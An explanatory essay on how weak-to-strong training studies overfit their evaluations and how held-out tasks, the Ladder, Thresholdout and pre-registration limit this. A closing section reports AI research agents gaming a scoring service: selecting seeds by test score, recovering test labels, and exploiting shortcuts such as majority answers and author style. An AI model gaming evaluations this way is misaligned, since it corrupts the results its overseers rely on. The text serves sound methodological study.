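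Splitting related tasks between tuning and testing also makes the held-out tasks a poor test of whether the method works on something new. If the OpenAI team drew its eight tuning datasets at random, there was an 85% chance that they included at least one part of ETHICS and left out at least one other. Nobody outside the team can tell whether this happened, because the names of the tuning datasets are hidden. The precaution of keeping related examples together makes sense for whole datasets too. They can be grouped by origin and subject, with each group assigned entirely to tuning or to testing.

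A team should at least check for exact duplicates. *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of tools for finding readable features in a model's activations, tests its tools on families of examples not used in training. The researchers excluded six of these families because they were exact copies of others in the pool.

### Choosing the tasks and opening them

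Dividing tasks at random makes the development and held-out groups comparable on average. If PGR is then lower on the held-out tasks by more than chance would explain, overfitting is the likely cause. A team can instead hold out the tasks that differ most from the rest, such as the only ones about mathematics. This is a harder test, and a more relevant one for a method meant to work on tasks nobody can check. But a drop in PGR is then difficult to interpret, because the held-out tasks may be harder for every method. Running ordinary fine-tuning on the same tasks helps to distinguish this from overfitting. With enough tasks, a team can do both and report two sets of held-out scores.

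Some tasks turn out to be useless once the team opens them because the supervisor already matches the ceiling, leaving no gap to recover. The team should set a rule for such tasks beforehand, such as excluding any task with a gap of less than 5 points. If it makes the rule afterwards, it may be tempted to call tasks unsuitable because the method failed on them.

Held-out scores are most informative the first time anyone sees them, so the team should look at them only when it would be willing to publish the method as it stands. If the team compares three finished candidates on the held-out tasks and keeps the best, those tasks become development tasks. The same happens if the team studies a failure on those tasks and revises the method. It may do so, but it then needs other tasks to show that the revision worked, and it should report both results.

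A team that expects to need a second attempt can divide its held-out tasks in advance, but each test then has less statistical power. With 14 tasks in two batches of seven, the method has to win on all seven tasks in a batch to pass the sign test, since winning on six gives a p-value of 0.125. A method that helps on 80% of tasks would pass with a given batch about one time in five.

### The same datasets with other models

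In 2024 EleutherAI in effect ran an outside test of the OpenAI results, with Alibaba's Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Meta's Llama 3 8B as the student. Neither model had been used to develop the methods. However, EleutherAI reused the 22 datasets from the OpenAI study, one of them in two versions, and added only two others. The test can therefore show whether the results depend on OpenAI's models, but it shows little about whether they depend on the datasets.

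The basic finding held up very well. On four datasets, three of them from ETHICS, the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored almost perfectly, which left no gap to measure. The student beat its supervisor on all of the other 21. If each had been equally likely to win on any given dataset, the chance of a result this one-sided would be about one in a million.

The confidence objective beat ordinary fine-tuning on 16 of the 21 datasets, but whether the improvement is statistically significant depends on the test. EleutherAI reports one-sided p-values of 0.135 from a paired t-test, which uses the size of each difference, and 0.079 from a Wilcoxon test, which uses their ranking by size. A sign test on the same 16 wins gives 0.013, or 0.027 two-sided. This p-value is much lower because the sign test ignores size, which suggests that some of the five losses were large compared with the typical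 win. A team that chose among these tests after seeing the results could report either a success or a failure.

The experiment also neither confirms nor refutes the rise to nearly 80%, because OpenAI's results predict only a small effect at this scale. Using rough assumptions about GPT-4, EleutherAI estimated where its own pair of models would fall on OpenAI's curves, and found that the confidence objective made little difference there either. On the same assumptions, the Llama student has about one 60,000th of GPT-4's training compute, and only about 250 times as much as its supervisor. OpenAI's models spanned a factor of about ten million in training compute.

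EleutherAI tried several other changes, such as having the trained student relabel its own training data for a fresh copy of itself, penalizing uncertain predictions, and using probes to filter or replace the weak labels. None improved the results consistently across datasets. The researchers also varied the probes' settings and which layers the probes read, but found no clearly better combination. Trying many variants and reporting the best can make a method look better than it is, but can't explain why these methods failed, so the negative results are fairly trustworthy for this one pair of models.

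### What later teams held out

Some later studies of weak-to-strong training did not set any task aside. Shi and colleagues tested their filtering method on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH, and do not mention keeping any task out of the search for thresholds. In an extra round of filtering with one family of models, the best threshold they tried was 100% agreement on GSM8K and 30% on MATH. On MATH, lowering the threshold from 40% to 30% raised the PGR from about 120% to 134%. The test set has 500 problems, and this rise comes from six more correct answers. They could have chosen the threshold on GSM8K and applied it unchanged to MATH.

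*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proposes a measure, calculated from the models' internal representations, for predicting how well weak-to-strong training will work. The researchers used the same settings for every dataset in one experiment, but in another they tuned the settings for each dataset and reported the best result. Even the worst settings they tried in the second experiment gave a correlation of about 0.6, so tuning did not produce the whole result. However, they did not test the tuned version on any dataset that they had not used for tuning.

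Other researchers train on one dataset and test on different ones. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to predict whether a strong model knows the answer to a question. The classifier learned only from ARC, a set of science questions, but carried over to some degree to five other datasets, including ones on reading comprehension and maths. *EnsemW2S* (2025) combines several weak supervisors. In one test, the supervisors and the student learn from one set of maths questions and then answer another.

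These experiments test whether the trained model, as well as the method, generalizes to new datasets. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained a new supervisor and a new student for every dataset, so their held-out tasks tested only the method. Reusing the trained model is a more demanding test of the model, but it guards against overfitting to the evaluation only if the researchers did not look at scores on the new datasets while designing the method.

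Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, show that testing only on the training dataset can hide poor results on other datasets. They trained reward models on weak labels from one set of human preferences and tested them on other sets about the same broad subject, either helpfulness or harmlessness. In one case, a student trained with the confidence objective had a PGR of 1,537.5% on the dataset it had trained on. On another dataset about harmlessness, it scored 0.39 points below its supervisor after a deduction for any loss on the original dataset. The PGR is so large mostly because the gap between supervisor and ceiling is tiny. If they were 0.08 points apart, a gain of 1.23 points would produce it. Le and colleagues also report plain differences in accuracy, which a small gap doesn't inflate.

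Their own method, ANCHOR, keeps the student's internal representations close to those of the original pretrained model. It was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. These comparisons are far from independent, because they come from only six datasets and two model families, and 24 of them use a score that is identical to another score unless the student falls below its supervisor on the original dataset. Le and colleagues also report that a Qwen student trained with ANCHOR on one helpfulness dataset gained 4.69 points over its supervisor on a second dataset but lost 2.61 on a third. If they had held out only one of those two datasets, they would have seen either a clear success or a clear failure.

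Studies in neighbouring fields show that stricter designs need not lower scores much. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) chose two settings using one network on one image dataset, then kept them for every other dataset and network, accepting that tuning for each dataset might have given slightly better scores. Every other dataset was therefore a held-out task for those two settings.

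*A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* also lets readers check the separation. It trains its tools on 16 families of examples and tests the finished tools on others from a pool built beforehand. Anyone can search the released training scripts and confirm that the held-out families do not appear in them. This proves that the tools did not train on those families, which is more than outsiders can establish about the OpenAI datasets, whose names are hidden. It doesn't prove that nobody looked at the held-out scores during development, because training scripts don't record that.

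## Limiting, recording and reporting the checks

While a method is still changing, its developers need some ground-truth feedback to tell improvements from setbacks. They can get it from the development tasks without seeing every score in full. Two algorithms from 2015 limit what a team learns each time it scores a variant, and several simpler measures provide some of the same protection. All of them require the team to give up information or labels, and most protect only against overfitting to the sample of questions, so a method can still overfit to the task.

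### The Ladder

The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed in *The Ladder*, was designed for the public rankings of machine-learning competitions. The team submits a variant, and a script scores it on protected ground-truth labels that the team never sees. The script then follows two rules:

1. If the score beats the last released score by more than a set step, round it to the nearest multiple of the step and release it.
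2. Otherwise, release the last score again.

With a step of 0.01, four variants give these results:

| Exact accuracy | Score to beat | Released score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.700 | none | 0.70 |
| 0.704 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 0.709 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 0.716 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The second and third variants scored slightly higher than the first, but the team doesn't learn this. As far as it knows, they could have scored 0.55. The fifth variant will have to score above 0.73.

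Each release raises the score by at least one step, so a team that starts at 0.70 can see at most 30 more releases, no matter how many variants it tries. Chance variation in the scores therefore has few opportunities to influence the next variant.

Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder with a version of the guessers' trick, using 4,000 random labels. When the guessers got almost exact scores, as Kaggle's competitors did, the reported result quickly moved away from the truth. Under the Ladder, it stayed about as accurate as the best score from a list of guesses fixed in advance. They also used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 submissions to a real Kaggle competition, and the ranking hardly changed. That competition had already shown little overfitting, so this second test shows only that the Ladder does not distort a ranking much.

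The Ladder's mathematical guarantee is of little use for test sets of the usual size. For 100 variants and a step of 0.01, the published formula requires more than 200,000 questions to keep the released score within 6 points of the truth with 95% probability. A team with 1,000 questions can still use the Ladder as a sensible rule, but without the guarantee.

Blum and Hardt also describe a version without a fixed step. It compares the new variant with the best earlier one on the same questions and uses the standard error of the difference as the step. The step is about 0.01 if the two disagree on 100 of 1,000 questions, and about 0.02 if they disagree on 400. The test is lenient, since a variant that is no better would pass roughly one time in seven.

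A team should share one Ladder. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so five researchers using separate Ladders could need five times as many labels.

The team should also choose one average over its development tasks in advance and release only that. Allouah and Duchi show that this reduces the problem to the one the Ladder was built for, however many tasks go into the average. A separate Ladder for each of eight tasks would allow up to eight times as many releases, and letting the team choose any weighting is far worse. In Allouah and Duchi's attack on HELM Capabilities, a benchmark with five tasks, requiring an improvement of half a point cut the rate of false winners from 56% to 8% with overall scores, but only from 93% to 67% with task-by-task scores.

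### Thresholdout

Thresholdout, by Dwork and colleagues, gives the team a score for every variant. It uses two labelled sets, a comparison set that the team may inspect freely and a protected set that it may not. For each variant, the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes the variant's accuracy on both sets.
2. If the two accuracies differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, it returns the accuracy on the comparison set. It adds random noise to the threshold each time.
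3. If they differ by more, it returns the accuracy on the protected set, again with some noise, and deducts one from a budget.
4. Once the budget is used up, it returns no more scores.

Suppose a variant scores 0.74 on the comparison set and 0.72 on the protected set. The team receives 0.74 and learns only that the protected score is close to it. The next variant scores 0.79 and 0.73. This time the team receives the protected score with noise added, something like 0.735, and its budget falls from five to four. The noise prevents the team from working out individual labels by submitting variants that differ on a single question.

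Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on their 10,000 useless attributes, where ordinary checks against a holdout set had made a worthless classifier look 63% accurate. The reported accuracy now stayed within about 4 points of the true 50%. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes did carry information about the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. In both experiments, the researchers used looser settings than their proof requires. The proof's settings are impractical, because keeping 100 answers within 5 points of the truth with a budget of five would require about 28 million protected examples.

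In weak-to-strong experiments, the natural comparison set is the training set, but the student's training labels are weak. Agreement with those labels differed from true accuracy by 18 points for the copying student described earlier and by 6 points for the correcting student. Both differences exceed the 4-point threshold, so almost every check would use up some of the budget and reveal a protected score.

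The comparison set therefore has to come from the ground-truth labels of the development tasks. If a team splits 2,000 of these labels equally, each half gives a noisier score than the full set. A variant's scores on the two halves will differ by more than 0.04 about one time in twenty, even if the variant was fitted to neither half.

Dwork and colleagues point out that the first estimate need not come from a labelled set. It could be a researcher's prediction, or agreement with the weak labels after a correction for their known bias. The budget then lasts, provided these estimates are usually close.

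### Pass or fail

In *The Generic Holdout*, Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) limit the feedback from each test to a single bit. A research team explores one part of the data freely. When it has a promising variant, it specifies a statistical test, for example of whether the variant beats ordinary fine-tuning on the protected questions, and learns only whether the variant passed. It stops testing after a small number of variants have passed.

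This works because every answer before the first pass is "fail", so the team could have produced the same sequence of variants without any labels, by assuming that each one failed. The protected labels therefore didn't influence which variants the team proposed, and the usual correction for a list fixed in advance is enough. For 40 variants and an overall error rate of 5%, each test must be significant at the 0.05/40, or 0.125%, level. If the standard error of the difference is 1 point, a variant needs a lead of about 3 points, compared with 1.6 for a single test.

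If the team wants to continue until it has two successes, the first success will influence what it tries next, so the significance level for each test falls to 0.05/40² and the required lead rises to about 4 points. In general, if the team tries s variants, stops after k successes, and uses tests with a false-positive rate of p, the probability of any false success is at most sᵏp.

The team doesn't learn how close a failed variant came to passing, which makes it harder to decide what to change. It also doesn't learn how large a success was. Nakkiran and Błasiok recommend keeping another set of examples to measure that.

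The method suits a search for one or two successes. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extends it to a long series of small improvements. Its procedure, REUSE, compares each new version with the current one on the protected questions that only one of the two answers correctly. It reveals only whether the new version replaces the current one. It divides the permitted 5% risk of error among all the sequences of decisions that could have come before.

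The evidence required therefore increases during the project. Suppose a team submits one version per round, each differing from the current one on 100 questions, and reserves half of the error budget for estimating the size of the gains. A new version has to win on 63 of the 100 questions in the first round and on 82 in round 40, after three replacements.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a classification dataset, with a language model proposing changes to the classifier for 200 rounds. With 2,000 protected examples, always accepting the best-scoring change led to about 390 accepted changes in 30 runs, 75 of which were false improvements. REUSE accepted about 95 changes, none of them false improvements, and the final classifiers were equally good. Dividing the error budget evenly over all possible comparisons also prevented false improvements, but it was so strict that the classifier improved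 by only 2.4 points, compared with 7.0 for REUSE. The researchers judged all these improvements on new examples from the same dataset, so the results don't measure how well the classifiers fit the task.

### Simpler measures

Most teams will use something less elaborate. The table compares the options by what they cost and by which kind of overfitting they reduce.

| Measure | What the team gives up | Fitting the sample | Fitting the task |
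|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder | Small gains, and all news of setbacks | Reduces it | Little effect |
| Thresholdout | Half of the open labels, some precision | Reduces it | Little effect |
| Generic holdout | How narrowly a variant passed or failed | Prevents it, up to a chosen error rate | Little effect, unless whole tasks replace questions |
| Cap on checks | Ideas that come after the cap | Reduces it | Reduces it |
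| Coarse scores | Small gains | Reduces it slightly | Little effect |
| Labels held by a separate party | Time, and a look at individual errors | Enforces the other limits | Enforces the other limits |
| Plan registered beforehand | Freedom to react to the scores | Prevents it for decisions fixed in the plan | Prevents it for decisions fixed in the plan |
| Fresh examples for each round | Many more labels | Prevents it between rounds | No effect |

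The Ladder does little to stop methods from being fitted to the development tasks, because it reports a score for every large improvement, including those that depend on a property of those tasks.

Blum and Hardt call limits on submissions and on the precision of scores "poorly understood heuristics". A cap on submissions helps more when each score influences the next variant than when the variants form a fixed list, because the first few variants in a fixed list cause much of the score inflation. The team has to define what counts as a check before it can count checks. For example, a plot of ground-truth accuracy at 20 points during training gives 20 scores, even if a researcher made it only to find a bug.

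Rounding a score preserves most of its information. An exact accuracy on 1,000 questions can take 1,001 values, or about 10 bits, while one rounded to a whole percentage point can take 101 values, or 6.7 bits. Blum and Hardt prove that the guessers' trick works even with 4,000 questions and scores rounded to about 1.6 points, because the guessers still learn something from every submission. The main benefit of rounding is psychological, because it keeps people from getting excited about a gain of 0.3 points.

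A colleague outside the team, or another organization, can hold the labels and run the scoring script. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest that journals could do this and answer each submitted hypothesis with a single bit. By itself, this arrangement gives no statistical protection if whoever holds the labels returns an exact score on every request. But it makes a limit on the number of checks enforceable and produces a record that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. In a weak-to-strong experiment, whoever holds the labels also has to train the supervisors and strong-ceiling models for the held-out tasks, since both need ground-truth labels.

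Before seeing any scores, the team can register a plan of what it will do. A plan that covers the whole project defeats the purpose of development, because the team can't learn from its results. The team can still register a list of candidate settings, and Farzaneh and Simeone describe tests that limit the risk of approving any unreliable setting on the list. A plan is most useful for the held-out tasks, where the team should not be reacting to scores anyway.

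Using new questions in every round removes the influence of earlier scores on the same questions. But spreading 2,000 questions over 20 rounds leaves only 100 per round, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 4.6 points, so a team would detect only large improvements. Testing several variants in the same round still favors those that score well by luck.

The team could reduce overfitting to the tasks by applying the generic holdout to a separate group of development tasks and counting each task as one example. With 14 such tasks and up to 40 variants, a variant would have to beat ordinary fine-tuning on at least 13 tasks to pass. A method that helps on 80% of tasks would pass about one time in five.

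### What to record and report

These limits help readers only if they know which ones the team used. For each check, the scoring script can log the date, the variant, the tasks, the score released and who received it. Such logs would also help show how often ordinary development encounters the weakness that Allouah and Duchi exploited. They note that finding this out would require tracing which comparisons guided later models.

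A paper can summarize the log in five items:

1. **The number of variants scored against ground-truth labels**, including abandoned ones and early experiments with cheaper models. The reader needs it to estimate how much luck the best score contains.
2. **Who saw which scores.** An average over eight tasks reveals much less than eight separate scores, and a researcher who has seen a held-out score can't forget it.
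3. **Which settings the team tuned on each task**, and which it carried over unchanged. A threshold chosen separately for every task is a different method from one threshold for all.
4. **The date on which the team opened the held-out tasks**, next to the date of the last change to the method. If the last change came later, the tasks were development tasks.
5. **Results on tuned and held-out tasks, shown separately**, for both the new method and ordinary fine-tuning, with the supervisor and ceiling scores.

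### A project from start to finish

Suppose three researchers want to improve weak-to-strong training by filtering out doubtful weak labels. They have 20 yes-no datasets from unrelated sources. They randomly choose eight as development tasks and hold out the other 12, along with a student model from a second model family.

Each development task has 3,000 ground-truth test labels. The team may inspect 1,000 of them freely. It may test against another 1,000 only through a Ladder mechanism, and the last 1,000 stay sealed until the method is final. A colleague outside the team holds the last two groups and all the labels for the held-out tasks.

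On 2 March the team registers a plan to make at most 40 checks through the Ladder, with a step of 0.01 in average accuracy over the eight tasks. It will use the same filter threshold for every task. On the held-out tasks, it will count wins over ordinary fine-tuning.

The supervisors average 62% on the development tasks, and the ceilings average 82%. The first check scores ordinary fine-tuning, and the Ladder releases 0.70. Over the next ten weeks, the team scores 35 variants of its filter, and the Ladder releases four new scores: 0.72, 0.73, 0.75 and 0.76. In April, someone runs the scoring script on the wrong folder, and two of the researchers see a result for one of the held-out tasks. They note this in the log and remove the task from the held-out group, which leaves 11 tasks.

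The team makes its last change on 12 May, and on 15 May the colleague opens the sealed labels and the held-out tasks. The performance gap recovered (PGR), calculated from average accuracies, is as follows:

| Labels used for scoring | Ordinary fine-tuning | Filtering method |
|---|---|---|
| Development tasks, open questions | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Development tasks, questions behind the Ladder | 0.40 | 0.72 |
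| Development tasks, sealed questions | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| 11 held-out tasks | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 11 held-out tasks, held-out student model | 0.41 | 0.46 |

The difference between two of these development scores has a standard error of about 0.03 from the choice of questions. The drop from 0.72 on the questions scored through the Ladder to 0.69 on the sealed questions could therefore be chance. The drop from 0.78 on the open questions to 0.69 is too large to be chance, so the team has partly fitted the method to the open questions, which it inspected freely.

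On the held-out tasks, the method's PGR falls to 0.55, while ordinary fine-tuning stays at 0.40. The held-out tasks therefore don't seem harder in general, and the method's PGR probably falls because the filter suits the development tasks. With so few tasks, the drop could also be due to chance. If the method's PGR varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average PGRs of two random groups of eight and 11 tasks would differ by at least 0.14 about 13% of the time.

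The method still beats ordinary fine-tuning on 10 of the 11 held-out tasks (two-sided p = 0.012). With the held-out student model it wins on only seven, which could easily happen by chance (p = 0.55). The team has good evidence that filtering helps on new tasks with the first family of models, but almost none that the same threshold works with the second.

The team reports 36 scored variants, including ordinary fine-tuning. It also reports the Ladder and its five released scores, the single threshold, both dates in May and the mistake in April. Its main result is a PGR of 0.55 against 0.40 on held-out tasks, and beside this it reports that it did not show an improvement on the second model. Pooling the 0.72 from the eight development tasks with the 0.55 from the 11 held-out tasks would have given 0.62 and hidden that the gain over ordinary fine-tuning was less than half as large on new tasks.

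## When AI agents do the iterating

The three researchers in that example scored 36 variants in ten weeks. AI agents are language models that write code, run experiments and choose what to try next on their own, and they can score that many variants in a day. They can therefore fit a method to the development labels much faster than people, and in some recent experiments they did.

### Nine agents with unlimited scores

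In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study from April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 develop methods for weak-to-strong training. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small enough for a fine-tuning run to take less than two hours. Each agent worked in its own isolated computing environment, but they shared a forum for their findings and a store for their code. The researchers gave each agent a loosely worded direction, such as reweighting the training data, and otherwise left it alone.

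The agents developed their methods on one task, predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The researchers reserved two other tasks for later tests, judging whether maths solutions are correct and judging whether programs are correct. They removed all ground-truth labels, for both training and test data, from the sandboxes. An agent could send its predictions for the test questions to a remote service any number of times, and the service returned the PGR each time.

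Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on the same task, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents probably checked their scores far more often than the researchers did. Wen and colleagues report the time each side spent but not how many scores it requested. In 800 hours the agents could have done 400 two-hour fine-tuning runs, far more than two people could tune by hand in a week. Suppose the agents scored 400 variants and the researchers ten, on 1,000 test questions with a 20-point gap between supervisor and ceiling. If all the variants were equally good, picking the highest-scoring one would inflate the agents' PGR by about 0.21 and the researchers' by 0.11, which would explain only 0.10 of the 0.74 difference between them.

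The results from a second team of agents are another reason to doubt that the extra checks explain everything. These nine agents had the same unlimited scoring but no separate directions. According to Anthropic's summary, they all quickly settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human PGR, which is well short of 0.97.

The comparison is still unfair. The agents could invent new methods, while the researchers only tuned existing ones. The agents could also use each variant's score to design the next, which can inflate a result far more than picking the best from a fixed list. A fairer test would run an automatic search over the settings of the four earlier methods, with as many scores as the agents had, and then score the best method from each side once on labels that neither side had used.

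### Selecting seeds

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that, with unlimited scoring, "essentially our test set is a validation set with an OOD split". The OOD (out-of-distribution) split is the part of the test set whose questions came from different sources than the training data. The agents acted on scores that covered both this split and the rest of the test set, so neither could give an independent measurement of the final method.

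In an extreme case, one agent repeated this loop:

1. Train many copies of a student that differ only in their random seed.
2. Keep the copy with the best test score.
3. Use that copy to train the next generation of students.

Suppose the agent trains 20 copies whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point, and each measured accuracy has an independent standard error of 1.45 points. The top-scoring copy will appear about 3.3 points better than the average one. About 2.2 of those points are luck, and about 1 point is a real gain that the next generation can inherit. If each generation inherited the whole gain, five rounds would add about 5 points of true accuracy, or 0.25 of PGR with a 20-point gap.

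This gain would hold up on new questions from the same task, but the procedure is still invalid because a team without an answer key could not have found that copy, just as it could not have found the best moment to stop training. Agents also recovered some of the test labels through the scoring service.

Wen and colleagues tracked how complex the agents' methods became, since a method that combines many tricks may suit only one dataset. Complexity rose at first, then stayed almost level while PGR kept rising. This is some evidence that the later gains didn't come from adding more tricks, but they could still have come from choosing luckier seeds, which doesn't make the code longer.

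### Shortcuts that survived the out-of-distribution questions

On maths and coding, agents found ways to predict the labels that had nothing to do with weak supervision.

| Task | Training data and ordinary test | Out-of-distribution test | Shortcuts the agents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred chatbot answer | HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 | None reported |
| Correct maths solution | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from the AIME competition, 2024 and 2025 | The most frequent answer to a problem is usually correct |
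| Correct program | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO | Some models' programs are correct more often; running a program reveals whether it works |

For coding, the researchers balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty so that a model could not predict the label from difficulty alone. They also collected programs from several language models to avoid a bias towards one model's style. An agent still worked out how to group the programs by the model that had written them, and which groups contained more correct ones.

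Wen and colleagues found that the out-of-distribution questions, which were meant to catch methods that depend on quirks of the training data, failed to do so on maths and coding. Methods built on these patterns kept their high PGR, probably because the second set changed the problems but kept the procedure that produced the candidate solutions. If models that attempt a maths problem many times reach the right answer more often than any single wrong one, the most frequent answer is a good guess for both DAPO-Math-17K and competition problems. Similarly, a model's coding style shows in both easy and hard programs.

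A test has to change the property that a shortcut uses in order to expose it. For example, if each maths problem had exactly one correct and one incorrect solution, neither answer would be more frequent than the other. But researchers would have to suspect the shortcut before designing such a test, and Wen and colleagues write that none of them had predicted any of these behaviours. The agents also found new ones after the researchers patched the environment.

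Some of these shortcuts, such as picking the most frequent answer or running a program, even satisfy the rule that a method must work without an answer key. The labels were properly hidden, but the PGR still measured something other than what a strong model can learn from a weak supervisor. A team could check for this by replacing the weak labels with random ones, then replacing the strong student with a much weaker model. If the score stays high both times, the method uses neither the supervision nor the strong model's abilities.

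### Why capping the submissions did little

Wen and colleagues report that giving the agents fewer scores suppressed the behaviour only at very strict limits, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Ten scores in 300 hours would mean about 30 hours of work between scores. At any limit loose enough to be practical, the agents rationed their submissions and the behaviour returned.

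This makes sense because some of it requires few scores. Seed selection needs a score for every copy, so a cap on scores limits it directly. But an agent can see from the data alone that one answer to a maths problem is much more common than the others, and then needs only one score to confirm that using the pattern works. A cap reduces the luck in the best score but does much less against a method that exploits a real regularity in the dataset.

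According to Anthropic's summary, the team detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the evaluation. The 0.97 therefore doesn't come from any exploit the researchers know about, but it could still reflect kinds they didn't recognise.

### Two held-out tasks and one larger model

Wen and colleagues next applied two methods from the chat task to maths and coding. The better one had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The best human-tuned method reached about half that on coding. The second had a PGR of 0.75 on maths but lowered performance on coding. It relies heavily on the strong model's predictions before any training, which are much worse for code than for maths.

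The drop from 0.97 to 0.94 may understate the overfitting, because the researchers retuned the settings on both new tasks, though without adding or removing components. Maths and coding were therefore held out when the methods were designed, but not when their settings were chosen. Measuring how much the retuning added would require a run that keeps the settings from the chat task. The effect can be large, since the agents that Lin and colleagues studied lost up to 47 points when they could not use the test labels to choose among their programs. The comparison with the earlier methods is more reliable than the figures, because the researchers tuned the earlier methods by hand too.

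The second weakness is the choice of tasks. The researchers used maths and coding to test whether the methods generalize, though they had kept both out of development because agents could solve them by shortcuts. The agents found the methods on the chat task, so they probably did not design them around the most frequent maths answer or the style of a program. But a student can pick up any pattern in its training labels, and retuning by score would favour settings that let it do so. The result on maths is encouraging, but it would be more convincing on a task where the agents had looked for shortcuts and found none.

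The trial on a larger model used a third method. It uses the supervisor's confidence, the strong model's own preference between the two answers, and other signals to estimate how likely each weak label is to be wrong, then trains the student on the corrected labels. This method had a PGR of 0.78 on the original chat task. In its summary, Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, but the research post lists higher PGRs for others. Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system and another set of helpfulness preferences, and the best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method that reached 0.97 has no reported test on a production model.

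Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the strong model's preferences, which were too weak to correct the labels. The model had to answer A or B in a single token, and they suspect that letting it reason first would work better. The trial changed the model, the data and the training system at once, so it can't show which change caused the failure.

They conclude more broadly that agents' ideas tend to exploit structures specific to the data and models they were found on. For example, one of the methods, with a PGR of 0.93, reinforces a student for keeping the same preference when the two chatbot answers swap places. This is legitimate and needs no ground-truth labels, but the signal exists only where a question compares two answers.

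### A second study with a separate test

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) kept development and testing further apart and used no weak supervisor. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train a known fault out of a small model. The study covered ten faults, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user against the truth). For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

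The measure resembles PGR. For each benchmark it gives the share of the distance from the untrained model's score to a perfect score that the method closes. The agents worked to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, which drops to zero if a single benchmark fails to improve. The other evaluations had separate jobs:

- **Choosing the method.** The researchers picked among the leading methods by their score on a held-out benchmark, which the agents never saw.
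- **Testing it.** They then ran Petri, an automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented scenarios, talked to the trained model for one, three or five turns, and also rated the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. Nobody selected a method by these ratings.

Chen and colleagues therefore call the held-out benchmark a validation set for that choice and call Petri the test. They also report that the method with the best development score beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten faults.

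On the development benchmarks, the best methods closed from 26% of the distance (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking, where a model exploits a flawed measure of success). In the audits, models trained with the selected methods were safer than the untrained model for almost every fault and conversation length. The methods also kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In four of the ten cases, the larger model came from another family, so this was a broader test than OpenAI's use of GPT-4, although no model had more than 14 billion parameters.

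However, an untrained model is a weak baseline, and some of the held-out benchmarks were less independent than others. For power seeking and privacy, the held-out tests were other parts of a benchmark that the agents had optimized for, much like the out-of-distribution questions in the April study.

One additional experiment shows that a single held-out benchmark can mislead. The researchers gave a team of agents only one benchmark to optimize, for resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text a model is processing). The winning method closed 70.9% of the distance on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others held out from the agents. On InjecAgent, the held-out benchmark of the main experiment, it closed 69.4%, so a team that tested the method only on InjecAgent would have judged it a success.

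Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Three teams each optimized a different benchmark, and every team improved on the one it optimized. On the benchmarks they had not seen, the winners' average change was within 0.03 of zero. Optimizing several benchmarks together evidently helps, and they recommend using as many as possible.

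### How much the top of the ranking was worth

The audits also allow a check on whether the last gains in development brought any benefit. For two faults, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different points in the development ranking, with 100 conversations per method. Lower ratings mean safer behavior.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
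| 1st percentile of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

A method from the middle of the ranking did about as well as the winner. On prompt injection, moving up to the middle of the ranking accounted for 6.2 of the 6.6 points of improvement. Chen and colleagues offer several explanations, including that small models may not be able to get much safer, or that the development benchmarks stop being informative beyond a certain point. They tested four methods on each of two faults, which is too few to distinguish between these explanations. Improvement would also level off if the methods were fitting the benchmarks rather than correcting the fault.

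In another experiment, the researchers had an AI judge reject any proposal it did not find novel enough, and compared the winning methods with those from ordinary runs. On sycophancy, this raised the best development score from 23% to 34%, but the new winner did worse in the audits and was barely safer than the untrained model. On power seeking, both winners scored 41%, but the novel one was far safer. Each comparison rests on single runs, but a team that knew only the development scores would have chosen the wrong method in the first case and had no basis for choosing in the second.

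### People, agents and equal numbers of tries

Like the April study, this one compared agents with people. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten faults, spending up to eight hours on each method. The best agent-made method beat the best human proposal on all seven faults, and the agents pulled ahead after 6.4 hours on average.

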